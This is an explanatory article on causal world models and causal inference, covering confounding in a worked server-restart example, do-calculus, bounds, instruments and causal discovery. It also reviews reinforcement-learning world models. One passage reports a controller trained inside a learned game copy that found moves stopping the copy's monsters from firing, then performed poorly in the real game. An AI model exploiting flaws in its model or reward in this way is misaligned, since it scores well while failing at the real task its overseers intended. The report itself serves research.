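# Causal world models learned from data and their use for estimating the effects of an agent's actions

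## What is a causal world model, and how does it differ from a purely predictive one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model of how an environment's states change, usually given the actions taken in it. A robot's world model might predict the next camera image from the current one and a motor command. Engineers build such models so that an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) can try a plan in the model before trying it in the world, where mistakes do more harm. Some AI safety researchers have also suggested using world models to estimate the effects of an AI system's proposed action, so that the action can be blocked if the estimated harm is too high.

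A world model used to estimate the effects of an agent's actions has to be right about what would happen if the agent took a certain action. Records of the past show what has usually happened when somebody took that action. The two can differ, even about whether the action helps or hurts, because people and machines seldom act at random, and their reasons for acting often have effects of their own. A purely predictive model captures what tends to occur together or in sequence, whereas a causal world model is built to predict what happens when somebody sets the action from outside, regardless of what usually prompts it.

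### A log of restarts and outages

Suppose half the faults on a company's servers are severe and half are mild. An engineer looks at each fault and either restarts the server or leaves it running. Restarting lowers the risk of an outage for both kinds of fault, and engineers restart mostly when the fault looks severe.

| Fault | Share of faults | How often engineers restart | Outage risk without a restart | Outage risk with a restart |
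|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The company keeps a log of 1,000 faults. For each fault, it records whether the engineer restarted the server and whether an outage followed. Severity is not in the log.

Engineers restart 400 of the 500 servers with severe faults, and 160 of those go down (0.4 × 400). They also restart 100 of the 500 with mild faults, and 10 of those go down. That makes 170 outages in 500 restarts, or 34%. Of the servers they don't restart, 60 of the 100 with severe faults and 80 of the 400 with mild faults go down, for a total of 140 outages in 500, or 28%. In the log, restarted servers therefore have a higher outage rate than the others.

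If the company restarts every server, 200 of the 500 severe faults (0.4 × 500) and 50 of the 500 mild ones (0.1 × 500) end in an outage, which is 250 in 1,000, or 25%. If it restarts none, 300 severe faults and 100 mild ones do, or 40%. Restarting therefore prevents 15 outages per hundred faults, although in the log, restarted servers had 6 more outages per hundred faults than the others.

A model that fitted this log perfectly would predict outages for 34% of restarted servers and 28% of the others. A manager who chose the action with the lower predicted rate would ban restarts, and the overall outage rate would rise from 31% to 40%. Yet the model describes the log correctly, and if the engineers keep deciding when to restart as they do now, 34% of next month's restarted servers will go down. The predictions mislead the manager because 80% of the restarted servers had severe faults, compared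 with 20% of the others. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes their association differ from the action's effect.

A longer log would only make the 34% and 28% estimates more precise. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) explain in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that when a confounder is unobserved, the effect of an action generally can't be recovered from such records without further assumptions, however many records there are and however flexible the model. Lange and Kording (2025) give an everyday example in *Causality in the human niche*. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, presumably because able students finish quickly, but this doesn't imply that struggling students should work less.

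### Mechanisms, graphs and do(a)

The difference between the two pairs of percentages comes down to one term in a sum. Write P(outage given restart) for the frequency in the log and P(outage given do(restart)) for the frequency when somebody imposes the restart. Then:

P(outage given restart) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

P(outage given do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

Both lines use the same risks, 0.4 and 0.1, but they weight severe faults differently. The first uses 0.8, the share of severe faults among servers the engineers chose to restart, and the second uses 0.5, their share among all faulty servers. The company could do the second calculation only by knowing the severity of the faults. Determining when observational data (records of actions that were not assigned by experiment, and what followed) allow such a calculation is a separate problem.

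A structural causal model makes the same thing explicit. It is a set of equations, one per variable, and each equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and some independent noise. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) states this formally as z_i = f_i(ε_i, parents of z_i), where ε_i is the noise and the parents are the direct causes. For the servers, let U1, U2 and U3 be independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

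- Severity: the fault is severe if U1 is below 0.5, and otherwise mild.
- Restart: the engineer restarts if U2 is below 0.8 (severe fault) or below 0.2 (mild fault).
- Outage: the server goes down if U3 is below the risk that the table gives for that severity and that action.

Each line is a mechanism, the rule for how one variable depends on its direct causes. The causal graph shows these dependencies, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from severity to restart, from severity to outage, and from restart to outage.

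An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable to a value from outside the system. In the equations, do(restart) replaces the second line with "the engineer restarts" and leaves the other two lines unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrow from severity to restart, because an intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable it sets. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses this definition, as does the rest of this literature.

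That last step assumes that forcing restarts on everybody changes neither how faults arise nor what a restart does to them. If the policy led engineers to restart servers without saving anything first, the third line would also change and the 25% would be wrong.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing that an engineer has just restarted a server puts the probability of an outage at 34%, because the restart is evidence of a fault. Doing is different because the company restarts servers whether or not they have a fault, and the probability of an outage is then 25%.

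Imagining otherwise means asking a counterfactual question about a particular past case. Suppose an engineer restarted a server with a severe fault and it still went down. We can use the equations above to work out whether it would have stayed up without the restart. An outage after a restart means that U3 was below 0.4. It was therefore also below 0.6, the threshold for an outage without a restart, so the server would have gone down either way.

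But that answer depends on a detail that no experiment on these servers could check. The third equation could instead use one random number when the engineer restarts and a separate, unrelated one when the engineer doesn't. The risks would still be 0.4 and 0.6, and the 25% and 40% would stay the same too, but a severely faulty server that went down after a restart would now have had a 40% chance of surviving without it. Restarting never causes an outage in the first version, whereas in the second it causes an outage in 16 of every 100 severe faults and prevents an outage in another 36. Even a randomised trial would produce the same data under both versions, because each fault gets either a restart or none.

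*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, proves by example that two models can predict the same outcomes for each action but disagree about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In both models, the first action leads to a next state U, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The second action leads to U in one model and −U in the other. Because U and −U have the same distribution, the models make identical predictions for each action taken alone. But switching from the first action to the second would never have changed the outcome in the first model, and would always have changed it by −2U in the second. This ambiguity doesn't matter to an agent choosing its next action by average outcomes, but it does matter to someone working out whether the agent's last action caused a particular accident.

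The three levels correspond to different kinds of model. According to a table in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), a statistical model predicts well when new cases come from the same process as the old ones, but fails under intervention. A causal graph together with its probabilities handles interventions but not counterfactuals, and a structural causal model handles both. The table lists only the statistical model as definitely learnable from data, with a question mark for the causal ones.

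### The asthma rule

A mistake similar to the server one nearly affected patients in the 1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project that tested machine learning methods for predicting each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One method learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

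The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. An admission policy based on the rule would have treated asthma as a reason to send a patient home, without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, on a measure where 1 means perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 means guessing. The project dropped the networks because they had surely learned the same asthma pattern as the rule learner, and nobody could read a network to find out what other patterns it had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and his team trained a newer, readable kind of model on data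 from the same study, covering 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Asthma again appeared to lower risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the team suspected had the same explanation.

Caruana and colleagues repaired the model by hand, either by deleting the asthma term or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. This removes the dangerous advice but doesn't estimate how much worse asthma patients would fare at home. That remains unknown because hospitals seldom sent them home, and they note that deliberately varying patients' care to obtain cleaner data is usually unethical.

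Unlike the server model, which includes the action but misestimates its effect, the pneumonia model has no treatment decision among its inputs. It therefore predicts the risk of death under whatever care such patients usually get. To decide whether to admit a patient, the hospital needs the probability of death if it sends this patient home, written P(death given this patient, do(treatment at home)).

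### When prediction is enough

Many decisions need no causal model. According to Rezende and colleagues, a well-trained predictor should do well on a new case if the process that generated the data has not changed. For example, the company's night-shift planner, who wants to know how many outages to staff for, can use the log as it stands because the staffing decision doesn't affect the servers, provided that the engineers don't change their habits.

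The second half of the Caruana paper has a good example of the difference between a predictive model and a causal one. The team trained a model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would be back in hospital within 30 days. For one patient it gave a probability of about 93%, and the six factors that contributed most were all drugs, among them cancer treatments, immune suppressants and a medicine against nausea. A hospital could sensibly hold a bed for this patient, but it would be absurd to withhold the nausea medicine to lower the score. Caruana and colleagues say that the model "is not causal" and leave human experts to infer the reasons behind the drugs.

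A predictive model is also enough when its inputs contain all the information people used to choose their actions. If the server log includes a severity column, an ordinary predictor will return 0.4 against 0.6 for severe faults and 0.1 against 0.2 for mild ones. Its recommendations are then correct even though it has no causal machinery. Much of the practical case for ordinary world models depends on this possibility.

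### World models that take actions as inputs

The world models now common in reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) estimate P(next state given state, action). *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an influential early version, built for a car-racing video game. One neural network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, z. A second network, with a memory h of what came before, learned P(next z given action, z, h). A controller with 867 adjustable numbers chose the steering, acceleration and braking. The system averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game.

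The formula has an action in it, which makes it look like a statement about interventions. Whether it is one depends on where the data came from. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, list the conditions under which P(next state given state, action) equals P(next state given state, do(action)):

- Consistency: the outcome on record after an action is the outcome that would have followed had somebody imposed that same action. "Restart" has to mean the same thing in the log and in the new policy.
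- Positivity: in every state that matters, each action has some chance of occurring in the data. If engineers never left a severe fault alone, the log would hold no information about doing so.
- No unmeasured confounding: either somebody randomised the actions, or nothing outside the recorded state influences both the action and the outcome.

Without them, they write, the formula "is only a predictive conditional". *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) also requires enough data on the actions in question and an argument that the data determine the effect.

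By this standard, the 2018 model has little problem with confounding, because its training data came from 10,000 runs of the game with random actions, which amounts to a randomised experiment. It is weaker on positivity, because random play reaches only some of the situations that a skilled player would. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) also describes a second experiment, in which the controller practised entirely inside a learned copy of a shooting game where the player must dodge fireballs. With the copy's randomness turned down, the controller survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the copy but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random (210). It had found ways of moving that stopped the copy's monsters from firing. Turning the randomness up made this exploit harder, and average survival was then 918 time steps in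 the copy and 1,092 in the real game.

The Dreamer agents, a series that began at Google and DeepMind, mostly do without random data. The agent in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) starts with a few random episodes, then gathers its own experience. It computes each action from the model's current state s and adds some exploration noise. The transition model estimates P(next s given s, action). The agent's design now limits confounding, as randomisation did before. Rezende and colleagues observe that any information an agent uses to decide, but the model lacks, confounds that model. Dreamer decides from the model's own state, so little should be missing, as long as the compressed state retains the information the agent used. The noise helps with positivity. The third generation also learns from its own interaction. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested it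 on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum.

By contrast, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on a fixed set of recordings, 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid human contractors, with no access to the game during learning. The players chose their own actions, sometimes using information missing from the model's input, which covers only the last 9.6 seconds of play. For example, a player might turn left because of a cave seen a minute earlier. Because the actions were not randomised, it is an assumption that the model's prediction equals the do-quantity.

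The team kept information about the current task from reaching the part of the network that predicts the future, so that only actions could influence the predictions directly. They call this crucial for avoiding "causal confusion". They also trained the predictions on a uniform sample of play, because oversampling the successful stretches would have made the model too optimistic.

The tests of Dreamer 4 involved interventions, since a person or an agent chose the actions afresh. Human players acting inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. After a player had placed a few blocks, that earlier model tended to fill in large structures, roughly as one would expect of a model that continues what players usually do. An agent trained only inside Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes of the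 real game and an iron pickaxe in 29%. These results are decent evidence that the model predicts the effects of many actions correctly. However, Minecraft is an easy setting for this, because much of what prompts a player's next move is visible on the screen.

### What the label covers

Researchers have used "world model" for all of these systems, and also for simulators, predictors of the next observation, compressed descriptions of a scene, and even the knowledge implicit in a large language model. Kori and Russo complain that the label "conflates distinct modelling commitments". A predictor specifies what is likely to come next, and a representation turns raw observations into usable variables. Only a causal model specifies mechanisms, and therefore what an intervention would do.

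One definition of a causal world model has five components: a space of observations, a space of actions, a space of structured states, the probability distributions that connect these, and a utility function that scores actions and states against a goal. In the accompanying example, a robot is at a table with a red block and a blue block. The model turns the camera image into a list of entities with attributes such as position and colour, then adds relations between them, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. It applies the action to this structured state and converts the result into a predicted image. The prediction therefore has an inference step, a transition step and a decoding step, and researchers can ask separately whether the data determine each one.

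The definition helps keep these parts separate, but it does not by itself make a model causal. The transition step is still P(next state given state, action), and the three conditions above give it its causal interpretation. Kori and Russo also assume that the model includes every relevant common cause, which for the server log would mean assuming that the problem doesn't exist.

Other definitions have different requirements. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) requires a learned approximation of a structural causal model in which actions are interventions and the noise behind each past event can be recovered, so that the model can also handle counterfactuals. Lange and Kording use a far more permissive definition, which covers any model that distinguishes an agent's actions and interventions from its observations, regardless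 of formalism. They doubt that structural causal models suit everyday life, where people apply what they know about cups to bowls, because such equations express this kind of analogy awkwardly at best. They value a model that is good enough to act on over a mathematical guarantee.

Even the permissive definition excludes the predictor trained on the server log. Its inputs include a restart column, but it does not distinguish a restart that an engineer chose from one that somebody imposed, so it returns 34% for both.

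## When can the effect of an action be calculated from observational data?

In the company's log, the outage rate after a restart is 34%, but the manager needs to know the rate if every server were restarted, which is 25%. Whether the company can calculate that second rate from its records depends on which variables it recorded and what it is willing to assume about how faults, restarts and outages affect one another.

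A causal graph states those assumptions compactly. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) took the graph as known and asked which effects a researcher can calculate from observational data. An effect is identifiable if the graph and the data determine it uniquely, so that any two structural causal models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities agree on P(y given do(x)). Finding two such models that disagree proves that the effect is not identifiable.

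This definition ignores sampling error by imagining an endless log. A company with 1,000 faults also has to allow for chance.

Most of the assumptions in a graph are in the arrows it leaves out. Leaving out an arrow from severity to restart assumes that severity has no direct influence on restarts. This is a much stronger assumption than including the arrow, which only means that severity may influence restarts, by whatever amount.

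### Adjusting for common causes

Suppose the log has a severity column. Write x for the action, y for the outcome, z for the severity, and Σ_z for adding up over every value of z. Then:

P(y given do(x)) = Σ_z P(y given do(x), z) × P(z given do(x))

= Σ_z P(y given do(x), z) × P(z)

= Σ_z P(y given x, z) × P(z)

The top line uses ordinary probability to average the risk over severities. The next line follows because restarting a server doesn't change how severe its fault was. The last line follows because, among faults of equal severity, the engineers' reasons for restarting are unrelated to the risk of an outage, so the risk is the same whether they chose the restart or somebody imposed it. Every term in the last line can be calculated from the log.

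This is the back-door adjustment formula. The earlier calculation of 25% for do(restart) is an instance of it, with severity as z.

Pearl's back-door criterion is named after the paths in the graph that connect the action to the outcome but start with an arrow pointing into the action. A set of columns is suitable for adjustment under this criterion if it contains no effects of the action and blocks all of these paths. Adjusting for a common cause or an intermediate step on a path blocks that path. A path on which two arrows meet head to head is already blocked, and adjusting for the variable where they meet opens it.

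Because of that last case, it is unsafe to adjust for everything recorded before the action. Suppose the company escalates a ticket if the engineer is overloaded or the server room is hot, and records the escalation but neither reason. Overloaded engineers restart more often, and heat causes outages. In the log as a whole, workload and heat are unrelated, so they don't bias the comparison. Among escalated tickets, however, those without an overloaded engineer must have come from hot rooms, so restarts are more common in cooler rooms. Adjusting for escalation therefore makes restarts look better at preventing outages than they are.

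If the company records every common cause, it can calculate the effect of any action on any variable in the graph. Bareinboim and colleagues show this by writing the probability of a complete record as a product with one factor per variable, here P(severity) × P(restart given severity) × P(outage given severity, restart). An intervention on restarts deletes the middle factor and leaves the others unchanged. If some common causes are unrecorded, the calculation is only sometimes possible.

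### When one action never occurs

The adjustment formula uses P(y given x, z) for every severity, so each action must sometimes occur in each situation, a condition called positivity. Pearl's definition of identifiability includes this condition, since it covers only cases where every combination of the recorded variables has a probability above zero.

Suppose the engineers restarted every server with a severe fault. The outage rate under do(restart) could still be calculated as 25%, because the log would still contain restarts at both severities. But the log would contain no severe faults that were left alone. Their outage risk could be anything from 0 to 1, so the outage rate under do(no restart) could be anything from 10% to 60%. Compared with never restarting, restarting after every fault could prevent as many as 35 outages per hundred faults or cause as many as 15. A regression model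 would still return a single number for do(no restart) by extrapolating from the mild faults.

Near-violations also make estimates unreliable. If engineers left 1% of the severe faults alone, the company would have to estimate the outage risk for untreated severe faults from 5 servers, and one more outage among them would move the estimated overall effect by 10 percentage points. The pneumonia data had the same weakness for asthma patients, because hospitals seldom sent them home.

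Recording more columns makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but it also divides the log into smaller groups. Twenty yes-or-no columns allow more than a million combinations, far more than the company's 1,000 faults.

### Working through an intermediate step

Sometimes the company can calculate the effect without the severity column. Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer, where an unobserved gene might cause both the cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, then records of smoking, tar and cancer are enough to calculate the effect of smoking on cancer.

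For the servers, suppose that a restart prevents outages only by freeing memory. The log has no severity column, but it does record whether the memory was free an hour later. This was so for 75% of restarted servers and, thanks to an automatic cleanup, for 25% of the others, regardless of severity. The outage rates were:

| | Memory free | Memory still full |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted | 0.25 | 0.61 |
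| Left running | 0.10 | 0.34 |

These rates are consistent with the original figures, since they average out to 34% for restarted servers and 28% for the rest.

The company starts with the effect of free memory on outages. Severity confounds this comparison, but only by way of the decision to restart, so adjusting for restarts removes the bias. Half the servers were restarted, and the adjusted risk is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.175 with free memory and 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.475 with full memory. The effect of restarting on memory needs no adjustment, because nothing influences both. Putting the two together:

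P(outage given do(restart)) = 0.75 × 0.175 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.25

P(outage given do(no restart)) = 0.25 × 0.175 + 0.75 × 0.475 = 0.40

These are the right answers, and the company got them without knowing the severity of a single fault. With z now standing for the intermediate step and x′ for each action on record, the general formula is the front-door formula:

P(y given do(x)) = Σ_z P(z given x) × Σ_x′ P(y given x′, z) × P(x′)

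Pearl points out that the front-door formula is an exception to statisticians' long-standing warning against adjusting for anything the treatment affects, though the adjustment takes two stages. The formula depends heavily on the assumption that the arrows missing from the diagram are rightly missing. If a restart also reloaded a corrupted settings file, part of its effect would bypass memory and the formula would miss it. If severe faults made memory harder to free, the 75% and 25% would be confounded. Few real actions work through one measured step this well isolated.

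### The three rules of do-calculus

The back-door and front-door formulas both come from a more general method, do-calculus. It consists of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do, each of which is valid when the graph meets a certain condition:

1. Drop an observation, if it carries no further information about the outcome once the stated actions and other observations are fixed.
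2. Replace an action with the observation of that action, if no back-door path between it and the outcome remains open.
3. Drop an action, if it has no effect on the outcome in the circumstances described.

The aim is to rewrite the expression until it contains no do, so that it can be calculated from observational data. In the derivation of the adjustment formula, rule 3 turned P(z given do(x)) into P(z), and rule 2 then turned P(y given do(x), z) into P(y given x, z).

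The method also finds formulas that people miss. Take a chain in which W affects Z, Z affects X and X affects Y, and suppose that one hidden cause links W with X and another links W with Y. Neither the back-door nor the front-door formula applies to the effect of X on Y. Pearl tried all the usual shortcuts on this graph and got nowhere until Bareinboim suggested do-calculus, which gives the answer in a few lines:

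P(y given do(x)) = [Σ_w P(y, x given z, w) × P(w)] ÷ [Σ_w P(x given z, w) × P(w)]

Here z can be any value of Z. If different values give different answers in a large dataset, the graph is wrong.

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to find every identifiable effect. Two teams independently proved in 2006 that they are. *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, by Shpitser and Pearl, gives one proof, and their *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* extends the result to effects within subgroups. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, by Huang and Valtorta, gives the other proof and also shows that rule 1 follows from the other two.

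Both teams gave an algorithm that takes a graph and an effect and returns either a formula for the effect or a failure. If it returns a failure, no method can calculate the effect from the graph and observational data alone, because two models with that graph can produce the same observations but different effects. The algorithm fails for the server log that records neither severity nor memory, where restarts affect outages and an unrecorded variable affects both.

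The completeness result assumes that the available data have a certain form, such as one log containing all the observed variables. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) gave what they believe is the first general formal definition of completeness. The 2006 results hold under this definition, but the three researchers found a counterexample for data in separate pieces. Their graph has four observed variables, and each of the three available data tables covers only two of them. The tables and the graph determine the joint probabilities of a further pair, but no sequence of do-calculus and ordinary probability rules can derive them. A company combining several incomplete logs could run into this problem.

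### What a larger log cannot settle

All these calculations start from a graph that somebody supplied. In general, no amount of observational data makes the graph unnecessary, a result that follows from the causal hierarchy theorem proved by Bareinboim and colleagues.

The theorem concerns three levels of questions, about seeing, doing and imagining. For almost every structural causal model, the answers to all questions at one level don't determine the answers to all questions at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, so for every model there is another that generates the same observations but implies a different effect for at least one action.

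Bareinboim and colleagues give a simple pair of models about a medical treatment. There are four equally common types of patient, and doctors treat two of them:

| Type of patient | Treated in the data? | Recovers in model A | Recovers in model B | Would recover if treated, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

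In both models, half the patients are treated and half of each group recovers, so the data show no association between treatment and recovery. In model A the treatment does nothing, so 50% would recover if everyone received it. In model B, 75% would, because the treatment would cure the type 2 patients, who never receive it in the data.

Knowing the causal graph isn't always enough to calculate an action's effect from observational data. In another pair of models from the same work, both have the same graph and produce the same observations, but the probability of the outcome under the action is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Their equations differ only in what happens when the action and a hidden cause take opposite values, which never happens without an intervention.

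The theorem therefore implies that no method can correctly answer every question about actions from observations alone, without further assumptions. A particular question may still be answerable with the help of a graph, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. It also doesn't apply to a learner that runs experiments, because experimental data already come from the second level.

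Later work makes the gap more precise. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a version of the result in which the exceptions are also topologically negligible. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information in bits. For one specially constructed family of models with n variables, a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but the number of bits needed to answer interventional questions grows with the square of n. This is a worst case, and the gap may be smaller in ordinary systems.

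### Bounds on the effect of a restart

If the company had recorded neither severity nor memory, its log would fit two models equally well. In the original model, restarts prevent 15 outages per hundred faults, while in the other, all faults are alike and restarts cause 6 additional outages per hundred. The log would still limit how large the effect could be.

Of the 1,000 faults, 170 led to a restart and an outage. Those 170 servers would also have gone down if the company had imposed restarts on everyone. The log contains no information about what a restart would have done to the 500 servers that didn't get one. Write r for the share of them that would have gone down after a restart. Then:

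P(outage given do(restart)) = 0.17 + 0.5 × r

Since r lies between 0 and 1, the outage risk under do(restart) lies between 0.17 and 0.67. The risk under do(no restart) is 0.14 + 0.5 × s. The 0.14 comes from the 140 logged outages among the servers that engineers left running, and s is the unknown share of the 500 restarted servers that would have gone down without the restart. Since s also lies between 0 and 1, this risk lies between 0.14 and 0.64. The effect of restarting is the first risk minus the second, so it lies between 0.17 − 0.64 = −0.47 and 0.67 − 0.14 = +0.53.

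People call such bounds assumption-free, but they require that a restart has the same effect whether it is imposed or chosen. Before seeing any data, the company knew only that the effect was between −1 and +1, so using the log halved the width of the range. When the action and the outcome each have two possible values, the range always has a width of exactly 1 and includes zero, so a log of this kind, however long, is not enough by itself to determine whether the action helps or hurts.

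Weak assumptions can narrow the range considerably. Suppose the servers that the engineers restart would, if all servers were treated alike, go down at least as often as the servers they leave alone. Then r is at most 0.34, the outage rate of the restarted servers, and s is at least 0.28, so the effect is between −0.47 and +0.06. The upper limit is the raw difference in the log, which seemed to show that restarts cause outages. If the company also assumes that a restart never causes an outage, the upper limit falls to zero.

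Sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Let d be the largest difference in outage risk that could remain between the restarted servers and the others if the company treated both groups the same way. Then r is within d of 0.34 and s is within d of 0.28, so the effect is between 0.06 − d and 0.06 + d. Concluding from the log that restarting is harmful therefore means assuming that d is below 6 percentage points. In the example the true values are r = 0.16 and s = 0.52, so the differences are 18 and 24 points. An engineer who knows that restarts go mostly to servers in serious trouble would find 6 points implausibly small, even without knowing the exact figure.

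### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that influences the action, has no other effect on the outcome, and shares no causes with the outcome. Pearl's example is the random assignment of treatment in a clinical trial where some patients don't comply, so the decision to take the drug isn't random.

Suppose the company's ticketing system suggests a restart for a random half of faults. Engineers restart 70% of the servers with the suggestion and 30% of those without it, and the outage rates are 28% and 34%, respectively. The suggestion therefore raises the restart rate by 40 percentage points and lowers the outage rate by 6. Dividing the change in the outage rate by the change in the restart rate gives −0.06 ÷ 0.40 = −0.15, which is the correct effect of a restart.

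This calculation is valid if a restart changes the risk by the same amount for every server, but here restarting lowers the risk by 0.2 for severe faults and 0.1 for mild ones. The ratio is the average effect on the servers whose treatment the suggestion changed, provided that the suggestion never stops an engineer from restarting. The figures above result if the suggestion raises the restart rate from 60% to 100% for severe faults and from zero to 40% for mild ones. It then changes the decision for 40% of servers with each kind of fault, so the ratio equals the average effect across all servers. If it had changed decisions only for mild faults, the ratio would have been −0.10, and a company with no data on severity could not have detected the error.

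Pearl explains that without assumptions of this sort, an instrument generally gives only bounds on the effect. In the half with the suggestion, 22% of servers were restarted and went down, and 30% were not restarted, so the risk under do(restart) is between 0.22 and 0.52. The half without the suggestion happens to give the same limits for do(no restart). The effect is therefore between −0.30 and +0.30, compared with −0.47 to +0.53 from the log alone. If restarts never cause outages, the range shrinks to between −0.30 and −0.06, because the risk can't be above 28% if every server is restarted, or below 34% if none are.

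The bounds narrow as engineers follow the suggestion more consistently, and if they always follow it, the instrument becomes a randomised trial of restarts. *A Characterization of Interventional Distributions in Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Tian, Kang and Pearl, 2006) derives inequalities that likewise bound effects the available experiments didn't measure directly.

### Checking the assumptions

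One objection is that the answer depends too heavily on the assumptions. A company gets 25% for do(restart) if it assumes severity is the only common cause and 34% if it assumes there are none, and it can't tell from the log which assumption is right. Researchers in the field generally accept this and have an adage for it, "no causes in, no causes out". Pearl says the method's basic limitation is that its results rest on causal assumptions that observational studies usually can't test.

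The method makes its assumptions explicit in a graph, so people can argue about them one arrow at a time. In Pearl's opening example, farmers fumigate the soil to kill eelworms, and the question is how much this increases the oat crop. The farmers decide which plots to treat, and their choices depend on how many eelworms there were last year, which nobody measured. The graph shows that eelworm counts before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season are enough to calculate the effect. It also shows that a hidden common cause of the crop and the end-of-season count would make the calculation impossible, but a hidden common cause of the crop and the count just after treatment would not.

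Researchers can also test some missing arrows against data. The farming graph has no arrow from the eelworms before treatment to the crop, because those eelworms can harm the crop only through the later populations. If the graph is right, plots with the same treatment and the same later counts should have the same average yield, whatever the earlier count was.

A different test applies to instruments. Suppose 60% of servers with the suggestion got a restart and went down, while 50% of those without it got a restart and stayed up. Since the suggestion is random, if it affected outages only through restarts, at least 60% of all servers would go down after a restart and at least 50% would stay up. That is impossible because the shares add up to 110%, so the suggestion must also affect outages in some other way. The test can miss bad instruments, though. With restart rates of 70% and 30%, as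 in the example, the two shares can't add up to more than 100%, so the company's suggestion would pass even if it were a bad instrument.

The graph for severity, restarts and outages has an arrow between every pair of variables, so any log is consistent with it. The company would need other evidence, most directly from a small experiment. If it made the next 200 restart decisions by coin toss, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is usually enough to tell a reduction of 15 points from an increase of 6.

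## How are causal graphs learned from data?

The formulas for calculating an action's effect require a causal graph, but a company may have nobody who can draw one. Causal discovery methods try to learn the graph from data. Observations alone can't answer every question about actions, so each method adds assumptions, such as that the data include every common cause or that the noise follows a certain type of distribution. If these assumptions are false, the method can return a graph with wrong arrows.

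### Arrows from independence tests

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It then removes the line between two variables if they are independent, either in the whole dataset or among cases with the same values for certain other variables. Finally, it adds arrowheads where it can infer the direction from the removed lines.

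In the escalated tickets example, suppose engineers are overloaded half the time, rooms are hot half the time, the two are unrelated, and the company escalates a ticket if either is true.

1. PC joins workload, heat and escalation in all three pairs.
2. Workload and heat are independent in the log as a whole, so PC removes the line between them.
3. The other two lines survive. Overload raises the escalation rate from 50% to 100%, for instance, and it still makes a difference among cool rooms alone.
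4. This leaves workload — escalation — heat. If escalation were a common cause of the other two, or a step between them, workload and heat would be associated in the log as a whole. They aren't, so both arrows point into escalation.

A variable where two arrows meet in this way is a collider. Now suppose the variables form a chain, in which hot rooms cause disk errors and disk errors cause outages. Say 70% of servers in hot rooms have disk errors, compared with 20% in cool rooms, and 50% of servers with disk errors go down, compared with 10% of the rest. The outage rate is then 38% in hot rooms and 18% in cool ones, so PC at first keeps the line between heat and outages. But among servers with disk errors, the rate is 50% in both kinds of room, and among servers without them it is 10% in both. PC therefore removes the line, which leaves heat — disk errors — outages.

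Disk errors can't be a collider, because heat and outages would then be independent in the log as a whole. Three graphs remain: heat → errors → outages, heat ← errors → outages, and heat ← errors ← outages. No test on these data can choose between them, because the same joint probabilities factor in all three ways:

P(heat) × P(errors given heat) × P(outage given errors)

= P(errors) × P(heat given errors) × P(outage given errors)

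= P(outage) × P(errors given outage) × P(heat given errors)

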